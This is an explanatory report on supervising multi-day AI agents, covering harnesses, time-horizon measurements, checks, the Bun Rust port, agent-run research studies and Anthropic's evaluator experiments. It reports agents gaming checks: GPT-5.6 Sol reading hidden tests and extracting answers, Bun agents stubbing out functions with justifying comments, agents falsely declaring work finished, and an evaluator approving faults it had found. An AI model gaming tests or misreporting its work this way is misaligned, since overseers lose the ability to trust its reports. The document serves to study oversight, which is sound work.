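# Multi-day AI agents in companies: supervision, self-critique and the limits of oversight

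## What a multi-day agent is and where people can supervise it

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the tools may include a code editor, a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps acting until it reports that the task is finished, it reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it. A run is all the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

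Companies now let some AI agents run for hours or days. Most of these runs are in software development, though other departments have started too, and the marketing company Monks has had runs of 36 to 48 hours. Oversight means people's ability to set limits, see what an agent does, stop it, and correct or reverse the result. Because nobody follows an agent's work continuously for two days, people have to exercise oversight at a few chosen moments, and software or other agents do much of the checking in between.

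### The loop and the harness

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a faulty payment page. The model reads the instruction and a list of the tools it may use, then produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do one thing, such as run the page's tests. Other software carries out the call and adds the result, perhaps an error message with a line number, to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call, this time to open the file with that line. This can continue for hundreds of rounds. Because every action passes through this other software, it can refuse a call or hold it until a person responds.

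Engineers call this software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. It gives the model its tools, stores its progress, divides its work and controls when checks happen. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a basic one in an evening from a script and a data file. He writes that most of what Google and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have added in their products makes this basic design recoverable, secure and observable at scale. A supervisor would want much the same additions.

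Bigger harnesses split the job among several agents. In one that an Anthropic engineering post describes, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it. Each part reflects its designers' guess about something the model cannot do alone. Those guesses can become wrong as models improve, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also notes. A result from one of these systems therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and it may not hold when a company changes either.

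### When the run outgrows the context window

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The instruction, the tool calls and their results fill that window, and a long run overflows it. The run can then continue in two ways. With compaction, the harness replaces the earlier history with a summary and the same agent carries on. With a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, whose only record of the earlier work is a written handoff from the previous agent.

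Either way, some information is lost. If a manager said at the start that the live customer records were off limits, that rule is in the agent's context on the second day only if the summary or handoff includes it or the harness repeats it.

Anthropic found that the choice between compaction and resets depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it treated as its context limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Resets fixed this where compaction had not, but they required more machinery and a handoff with enough information for the next agent to continue the work. Sonnet 4.5's successor, Opus 4.5, mostly did not do this, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran whole builds as one continuous session with compaction.

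An earlier post, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, described steady progress across many context windows as an open problem. According to *TL;DR*, duyet's notes on that post, the first agent leaves its successors a setup script, a progress log and a first saved version of the code. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarises two failures that occurred without such preparation. Some agents attempted everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a change. Others, starting later, saw that much of the work already existed and declared the whole project finished. The second failure is probably worse for a supervisor, since the run ends with a report of success. A side benefit of the handoff files is that people can read them too.

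### Running time and time horizon

People describe long runs using two measures of time. One is running time, which is how long the agent works. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), from 80,000 Hours, repeats Anthropic's late-2025 statement that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. Readers can infer little from this vendor-reported running time about how hard the work was or how often such attempts succeed.

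A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may need far less than 16 hours to complete a task of that length.

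The estimates have risen quickly, and the highest ones are hard to trust. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*), and its 80% horizon was about 4 hours by Naam's reading of METR's chart (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). On the same day METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

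In November, METR switched to an extended task set with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand and rounded, and presumably assumes METR's usual 50% success rate. Models did much worse in the same update when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

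A one-week horizon does not mean that a company can hand over a week of work, judging by evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its researchers' tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks that take a person around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and concludes that METR's charts are badly misleading. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools.

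Some of the gap comes from how METR measures time. It times skilled people who are new to the project. Naam acknowledges that an insider might do the same task up to ten times faster, so an hour on METR's scale is less than an hour of work by a company's own engineer. METR also concedes that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee. A company deciding how much checking it needs should give the in-house numbers more weight than the chart.

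### How errors add up, and what checks do to them

If each step in a 100-step run has a 1% chance of a fatal error, meaning one that ruins the result, the run has about a 37% chance of success (0.99^100), because all 100 steps must go right. Checks that catch and repair nine in ten errors would reduce the chance of a fatal error to 0.1% per step and raise the chance of success to about 90% (0.999^100).

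| Errors that checks catch and repair | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

With checks that make a 100-step run reliable, a 1,000-step run is only as likely to succeed as the 100-step run was without them. To keep the success rate the same over ten times as many steps, the checks must let through a tenth as many errors per step.

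The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally risky and that checks never do damage. None of these assumptions holds in real runs, and most of the differences matter for supervision.

The first assumption to fail is that an agent's successes and failures are independent. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to that model's 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With METR's pattern, and a coin toss only for the mixed third, the figure is 62.5%, and more attempts cannot raise it above two thirds. Errors within a run also depend on each other. Anthropic kept its planner away from technical detail because a mistake in the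 specification would affect everything built on it.

Some steps are also more likely to fail than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and on 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These figures are for whole tasks, not single steps, but a long project that includes both kinds of work will tend to fail on the kind with the lower success rate, so it makes sense to put the checks there.

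But many errors are not fatal. An agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and tries again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The 1% in the example should therefore count only errors the agent does not recover from by itself, and nobody knows that rate for a given company's work before trying the agent on it.

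Checks can also do harm. Suppose the checker still repairs nine errors in ten but spoils one good step in 200 by requiring a change that breaks something. The success rate over 100 steps then drops from 90% to about 55%.

### Three kinds of check

How many errors a check catches depends a good deal on where its information comes from. In self-critique, a model judges and revises its own work without new outside information. A separate evaluator is a second agent, often the same model with different instructions, that judges the first agent's work. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a test suite, a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run and rejects malformed code) or a measured outcome like the number of failed payments.

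Self-critique uses the fewest resources, but whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake. Anthropic observed that agents tend to praise their own output even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first, but Anthropic's engineers found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the original agent critical of its own work. This is one company's experience with its own models, without a controlled comparison.

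The categories can mix within one agent. For example, an evaluator that opens the finished web page and clicks a button gets outside evidence of whether the button works, but its grade for the page's originality is an opinion.

External checks can also fail, because an agent can pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted such attempts, and that METR considered none of these values reliable. Passing a test suite is good evidence only if the agent cannot read the hidden tests or tamper with them.

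### Where people can act

People can step in at six points, and the earliest is when the requirements are written. A person states what the agent should produce, what counts as finished and what it must leave alone. A correction at this stage takes one sentence. Companies are nevertheless tempted to give up this chance to step in. Anthropic's older harness required a detailed specification from the user, but in the newer one a planner writes it.

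Next, a person can approve a plan before the agent carries it out. In Anthropic's harness, two agents, a generator and an evaluator, agreed in writing on what "done" meant for each piece of work before any coding began. They communicated through files, so a person could have read and approved the agreement with little change to the system.

During the run, the harness can show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. This is the tightest control, but it scales badly. Answering 1,000 prompts at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, and most of them concern harmless actions. People become less attentive under such a load, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some companies replace the person with a permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

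A person can also watch agents and interrupt them, but this supervision can become very limited when one person runs many agents. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is more than 45 hours of agent activity per researcher each day. By mid-October, over two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Someone supervising that much work can only check samples or wait for an alarm. Alarms sometimes work, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI's internal monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

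People can review the result after the run ends. For code, they usually do this through a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. Review takes human time even when the agents are quick. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs of one evaluation should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Part of the delay comes from broken infrastructure, and part from several people checking the runs that software or a colleague has flagged as possible cheating.

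The last resort is to reverse what the agent did. Version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, makes this easy for software that nobody has released yet, but it can't undo a sent email or restore a deleted database that has no backup. Reversal depends on what someone set up before the run started, such as backups, a practice copy of the data, and access rights that prevent the agent from taking irreversible actions.

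## Two long runs: a code port that tests could check and research that they could not

In May 2026, a software engineer used AI agents to translate a large program from one programming language into another in 11 days. The result passed the program's tests and now runs inside a widely used product. That summer, researchers gave agents six days to work on each of two open research questions. The agents produced two complete papers, and the experts who had set the questions rejected both. The program already had a large test suite that provided an external check on the translation, while the research came with no such check. This is probably the main reason the outcomes differed, but the projects also differed in their models, budgets and human supervision.

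### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript developers. It runs programs and tests and installs packages, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought the project in December 2025. The fullest account of the port is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026). He discloses that he works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

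Sumner had written Bun in a language called Zig and wanted to stop using it because of memory bugs. A program has to release each piece of memory once, when it no longer needs it. Unreleased memory gradually fills the machine, and releasing memory too early or twice can crash the program. In Zig, programmers write the release instructions themselves, and Bun's developers sometimes missed one. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

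A port is an unusual programming task because the old program already does what the new one has to do. Bun's developers had also written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The agents could compare each new file with the old one, compile the new code, and run the tests to see whether the whole program behaved as before.

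Sumner made the main design decisions before any agent wrote Rust. He chose to translate all 535,496 lines at once, leave improvements for later, and keep the structure close enough to the original that anyone who knew the Zig code could read the Rust code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents also worked out how long the memory for each field in the program's data structures had to last. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them himself. He then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files.

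The port ran as about 50 workflows. Each was a loop that took a task from a list, gave it to one agent, had two or more other agents review the result, and applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of this code worked at first. When the agents began to compile it, they got about 16,000 errors, which a workflow sorted by file and handed out as tasks. The failing tests then became the next list of tasks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later all the tests passed on Linux.

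The reviewing agents used the same model as the writers but had separate context windows, and their only job was to find reasons why the code would fail. Sumner compares this to human code review, where the author's wish to finish can interfere with judging the work. It probably helped that the reviewers could check whether the Rust file did the same thing as the Zig file and followed the guide, which is a much narrower question than whether the code was good.

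For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong he changed the workflow's instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code used commands that hid or discarded each other's work, so he banned those commands. When agents were told to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Empty functions compile, so the check would have passed with the work undone. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

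He merged the Rust code on 14 May, once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried a number of commands himself and read much of the new code alongside the old. He cannot have read all of it closely, because the change added more than a million lines, and reading a million lines in 11 ten-hour days would mean reading about 150 a minute.

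The model usage before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Lockwood (2026), an outside developer, objects in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that this leaves out the test servers and all the work that agents and Anthropic employees did after the merge. His own figure of nearly $800,000 rests on a guess that the project kept spending $10,000 a day. But his objection is fair, because the $165,000 covers only the model usage needed to reach a version that passed the tests but that the team did not yet consider ready for release.

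### What the tests missed

The stable release, which Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced in *Bun 1.4*, came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. It also contained many new features, so the port does not account for the whole delay. During those 14 weeks, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuously feeding random input to Bun's parsers.

Some users adopted the Rust version of Bun before its stable release. Claude Code switched to it in June, and Willison (2026), a developer and blogger, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, put a preview build into production because it handled the memory leaks and connection failures Prisma had experienced with the Zig version. Prisma was promoting its own service at the time, though it had practical reasons to care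 whether Bun worked.

By early July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port, and all had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig both performed a step and checked its result. The matching line in Rust is left out of the version that users receive, so the step didn't run there, and a feature that refreshes a web page during editing failed in some cases. Developers' debugging versions kept the line and worked. In another case an agent had left a temporary number in place of the real one, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Small test projects would never reach that limit, but some real projects did.

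Other errors needed a different kind of check. *2026 W20* (2026), an unofficial digest of changes to Bun's code, records that in the week of the merge developers began to use Miri, a tool that detects forbidden uses of memory in Rust programs. The tests had passed despite a serious memory error in one of Bun's basic data structures, which the same work fixed.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) why anyone should trust the test suite with a million lines that nobody has reviewed, when it let so many bugs through in the Zig version. Kelley has an interest in defending his language, and "nobody" is too strong, but his argument is mostly right. Passing the old tests shows that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations the tests cover. That is good evidence that a port works, because a port is meant to behave like the old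 program, but it is weak evidence about everything else. The agents copied at least one old bug, an off-by-one error that the smaller file-name limit then exposed.

Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* said in May that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted, but that does not rule out changes. A change can be legitimate. For example, one test passed only if Bun gave an error on a file with 25,000 nested levels, but the Rust version needs less memory for such files and could read it. In such cases, someone other than the agent has to decide whether the test or the program is wrong.

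The promised gain in memory safety is real but incomplete. In one of Sumner's measurements, a process that built the same project 2,000 times ended at 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 before. However, about 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", which can do things the compiler cannot guarantee are safe. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, sees these sections as a sign that the port failed in its main purpose. That seems too harsh, since most of them are single lines that connect Bun to C or C++ libraries, and any Rust program that uses such libraries needs them.

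Piirainen's complaint about the project's backlog is harder to answer, because agents were proposing changes much faster than anyone was accepting them. Just before the August release, he counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. In late July, Lockwood had found 2,475 from the project's bot alone, up from 1,277 less than three weeks earlier.

After the release, it became harder to tell porting errors from ordinary changes. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), one developer's record of moving to the new version, lists four things that broke. At least some of these look like deliberate changes, such as stricter reading of a settings file.

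### Two research questions with no answer key

Researchers at Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere studied whether agents could do research that no automatic test can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask people who wrote that paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

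The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on some behaviour not covered in training.

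The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had dropped but not when the data had changed harmlessly, and the alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data. The agent also had to explain why the method suited this type of model in particular.

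For the main runs, the team used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had a computer with full web access, $3,000 of model usage, credits for graphics processors, and the ability to start further agents. It could check its remaining time and money at any point. The agents originally had five days, but the researchers added a sixth after both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had marked "Weak Reject". Nobody advised the agents on the research, and the researchers otherwise intervened only to repair the harness and to ask the agents to rewrite the papers more readably.

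The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken graphics servers, ran hundreds of experiments and delivered complete papers with code to reproduce the results. They did not get stuck in errors they could not resolve, although nine of the eleven collaborators who gave Kirgis and colleagues predictions beforehand had expected them to. The researchers who wrote the original papers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, and each of the agents' papers contained a minor finding that interested them.

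Yet on a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on TabPFN scored 1. The graders mainly objected that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent did propose a different alarm that beat two existing methods on artificial data, scoring 0.76 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real data its score fell to 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with the two existing methods on that data. In the personas paper, the agent picked the main traits by hand and barely justified its small training set.

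These numerical results came from experiments that really ran, so the agents had outside information. But they had no independent statement of which experiments would settle the question. They chose the data and the tests themselves, and a weak choice could not produce an error message.

According to the logs, both runs went wrong early. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out in the first 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets. Neither agent started again from a different idea, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The instructions required a paper and did not allow the agents to report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result.

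Each agent could also get criticism of its draft from a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI review tools. The separate reviewer never accepted a draft, and it named many of the flaws that the human graders later found, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed serious flaws among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that verdict too much weight. These runs also don't show how well the separate reviewer can tell good research from bad, because it saw no good paper.

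In the Bun port, a reviewer who found a mismatch with the Zig file had in effect described the repair. But when a reviewer correctly says that the research data are too narrow, somebody still has to think of a better experiment.

The agents also broke some simple rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which a program could easily have checked. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that instructions from early in the run had less effect as the harness compacted the agents' history. They reviewed the logs and found no hidden or invented results in the final papers. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported something, but the main agent had instructions to double-check such reports and noticed each time.

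The team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, in case the first result came from a poor match between Claude and OpenClaw. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars were left when it began to write. It improved on the first run by finding a dataset with a real change in it, but the researchers otherwise saw much the same failures. Its experiments were too small to support a conclusion, and it contributed nothing new.

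### Is the missing check the reason?

| | Bun port | Research runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 for much of the work | Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol in the repeat |
| Running time | 11 days | 6 days each, just over 2 in the repeat |
| Model usage | About $165,000 | Up to $3,000 each |
| Human steering | One expert for most of the run | None on the research itself |
| Standard for success | The old program and its tests | The judgement of experts |
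| Outcome | Merged after 11 days, released after 14 more weeks | Both main papers rejected |

The difference between the models could also explain the results. Fable 5 is stronger than Opus 4.8, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research. They did use it for a related job, improving the harness after the pilot runs. It drew broad conclusions from a single example and made changes that did not address the main problems. These errors resembled the failures in the research runs. The team had also seen an older model, Opus 4.6, build and publish a phone app by itself in a similar set-up. These were not controlled tests, but they show that a weaker model can complete a long engineering task and that a stronger one can show poor judgement when it gets no feedback that it is wrong.

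Comparisons within each case are more convincing because the model stays the same. In the research runs, the agents solved nearly every problem that produced an error, such as a crashing server, but failed at choices that produced none, such as which data to use. In the port, the known defects cluster in areas the tests did not cover. Both patterns are what one would expect if external checks explained the agents' success. The broken page limit is a useful exception because it shows that a clear rule did not help when nothing in the harness enforced it.

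The research may simply have been harder than the port, even though the port would have taken people longer. Sumner estimates the port at three engineer-years, while the original papers took months and each agent received only one question from a paper. But working time is a poor measure of difficulty here, because the port was large only in that it contained many small translations, which 64 agents could share. A research question does not divide so easily, and an early mistake in choosing the data spoils everything after it. Some of the success credited to the tests may therefore be due to the work coming in small pieces.

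Human steering is the hardest rival explanation to rule out with this evidence. When the Bun agents began to write empty functions, an engineer who had built the original program noticed and changed their instructions. No one played that role in the research runs, where an expert might have said on the first day that the dataset was too small. Sumner still had to supervise the port, but the tests made that much less work because he could use them to find where to look. More money alone would probably not have saved the papers, since the Claude agents left most of their budget unspent.

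These findings rest on one port and two research questions, with five research runs counting the pilots and the repeat. People also tend to write long public accounts of projects that worked. Another port has since followed, a TypeScript type checker that passes all of the language's conformance tests, according to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). Agents probably did most of it, given how Bun's developers now work, and if so it is a second success on the same kind of task.

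In both cases, the people reporting the results have a stake in them. Sumner's employer sells the model he used, and he supplied both the estimate of three engineer-years and the count of 19 regressions. But Bun's code is public and hostile readers have gone through it, so a broken port would have been hard to hide. In the research study, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions their own way, and co-authored the study. Some of the study's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and say so openly. The graders' reviews are detailed and partly agree with those of the AI reviewers, so prejudice alone is unlikely to explain the rejections. A cleaner test would give one model a set of tasks of similar size, with the same budget and the same amount of human help, and supply a ready test suite for only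 half of them.

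## One agent builds and another grades: Anthropic's application experiments

Most of the work a company might give an agent has no old program to compare the result against and no ready test suite. An engineer at Anthropic tried to make up for this by having a second agent inspect what the first one built. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes runs of up to six hours that began with a single sentence and ended with a working but flawed application.

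Anthropic ran the experiments because agents tended to praise their own mediocre work. The problem was worst in visual design, where quality is a matter of taste and no test can check the agent's judgment, but it sometimes also spoiled tasks with a clear right answer.

### Grading a matter of taste

Rajasekaran therefore started with web pages. Models do not answer questions like "is this design beautiful?" consistently, so Rajasekaran gave the evaluator four narrower criteria. Design quality meant the page felt like a coherent whole, and originality meant it showed deliberate choices instead of a template. Craft included spacing and contrast, and functionality covered whether visitors could find what they needed. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the other two counted for more. The criteria also penalised familiar signs of AI design, such as purple gradients over white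 cards. Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its grades closer to one person's taste.

The generator wrote a page, and the evaluator opened it with Playwright, a tool that lets software control a browser. The evaluator moved around the page, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again with a different one. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours. In one run, for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished but predictable dark page. In the tenth round, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery in which visitors walk from room to room through doorways.

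Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off. This is weak evidence that the pages kept improving, because the scores came from the same evaluator that the generator was trying to satisfy. Rajasekaran thought later versions were better on the whole but regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The designs also tended to get more complicated each round. A company using such a loop should probably save every version and let a person choose.

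Describing the best designs as "museum quality" in the criteria made the pages look more alike. Even before any evaluator feedback, pages from a model given the criteria were noticeably better than pages from a model without them. So part of the improvement came from writing down what good work looks like, which takes almost no time compared with hours of feedback.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

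For whole applications, Rajasekaran added the planner, which wrote the product specification. The generator then built the application one feature at a time, in blocks of work called sprints.

The specification was deliberately general, so each sprint needed a more exact definition of "done". The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, then revised the proposal with the evaluator until they agreed. The resulting lists of criteria were detailed, with 27 for the sprint that covered one game's level editor.

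At the end of each sprint, the generator checked its own work and handed it to the evaluator. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and tested the server and database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator got a description of the faults. An average grade might have let an attractive application pass even if it didn't work.

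In a later talk on the experiments, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report that the team tried showing the evaluator the generator's logs but preferred a short structured handoff. An evaluator that reads the generator's reasoning can also pick up the generator's mistaken confidence.

Even with an excellent evaluator, this arrangement has a weakness, because the evaluator compares the application with a specification written by another agent, the planner. If the planner has misunderstood what the customer wants, the evaluator will enforce the misunderstanding, and nobody will notice until a person reads the specification or uses the product.

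### The game maker

In the best-known example, Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full system, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a program for making simple retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), and a mode for playing the finished game.

The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to any key, because the code connecting them to the running game was broken.

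The full system took six hours and cost $200. The planner expanded the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation and an AI assistant for designing levels. This time the game worked, but the character overlapped with a platform it had landed on, and a wall in one level was too high to jump over. Neither program made it clear that users should create their characters before filling a level.

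According to the logs, the evaluator found specific faults during the build:

- The tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging.
- The delete key did nothing to a selected character, because the code required two settings and a click changed only one.
- A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed, because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

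Prabaker and Wilson add that the frame-order fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The generator had also been told to check its own work before each handover, so these faults had presumably survived a round of self-critique. This is better evidence for using a separate evaluator than the contrast between the two finished programs is.

The contrast is hard to interpret because so much differed between the runs. The full system ran for 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much. It also had a planner, a longer list of features and a guide to visual design. Each system was run only once. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result. Pressing one arrow key would have exposed the worst fault, so an instruction to play the game before finishing might have been enough to fix it. A fairer test would give a single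 agent the same specification, browser and budget. Prabaker called the full system an expensive experiment and did not recommend it as an efficient default.

### Tuning the evaluator

The evaluator did not work this well at first. In early runs it found real faults, then argued that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway, so someone who saw only its verdicts would not have known about them. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious faults.

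Rajasekaran corrected this over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, finding where its judgement differed from a person's, and changing its instructions. The evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions, and faults in features that a user reaches only after several steps.

A person still supervised the experiments, but checked the grading agent instead of every application. This takes less work per run but depends on how well that person reads the logs. Prabaker and Wilson advise reading the logs in full, because an agent's summary can leave out the observation that made a wrong action seem sensible. They compare an agent using a browser to a person who opens their eyes for a moment, closes them and then acts. This comparison helps a reader of the logs work out what the agent could see when it made a mistake. Prabaker also watches the agents at first and lets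 them run unattended only once their behaviour is reliable.

The team hopes to reuse much of this tuning, since a model tends to make the same kinds of mistakes in different web applications. Other kinds of work would need their own examples of good and bad results. Prabaker finds the scores useful for measuring progress on one product, but not very comparable between products or runs. A manager should therefore be careful about treating an 8 for one application as better than a 7 for another.

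### A music program and a stronger model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran tried to simplify the system. An earlier attempt to remove many parts at once had failed to match the original results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered. The next attempt removed one part at a time, starting with the sprints, because the newer model could build for more than two hours without anyone dividing the work. The evaluator then checked the application after the whole build instead of after each sprint. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built an application with fewer features without it.

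Rajasekaran then asked for a full music production program that runs in a browser. The run took just under four hours.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
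| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

After the first build, the evaluator praised the design but listed important features that users could see but not use. Users could not drag clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no knobs or pads to play. In the second evaluation, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything from the microphone. Users also still couldn't split a clip or change its length by dragging its edge.

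These faults are much like the empty functions in the Bun port. They remained even though the generator had tested its work before the first handover, so the separate evaluator was still useful with a stronger model on a project of this size.

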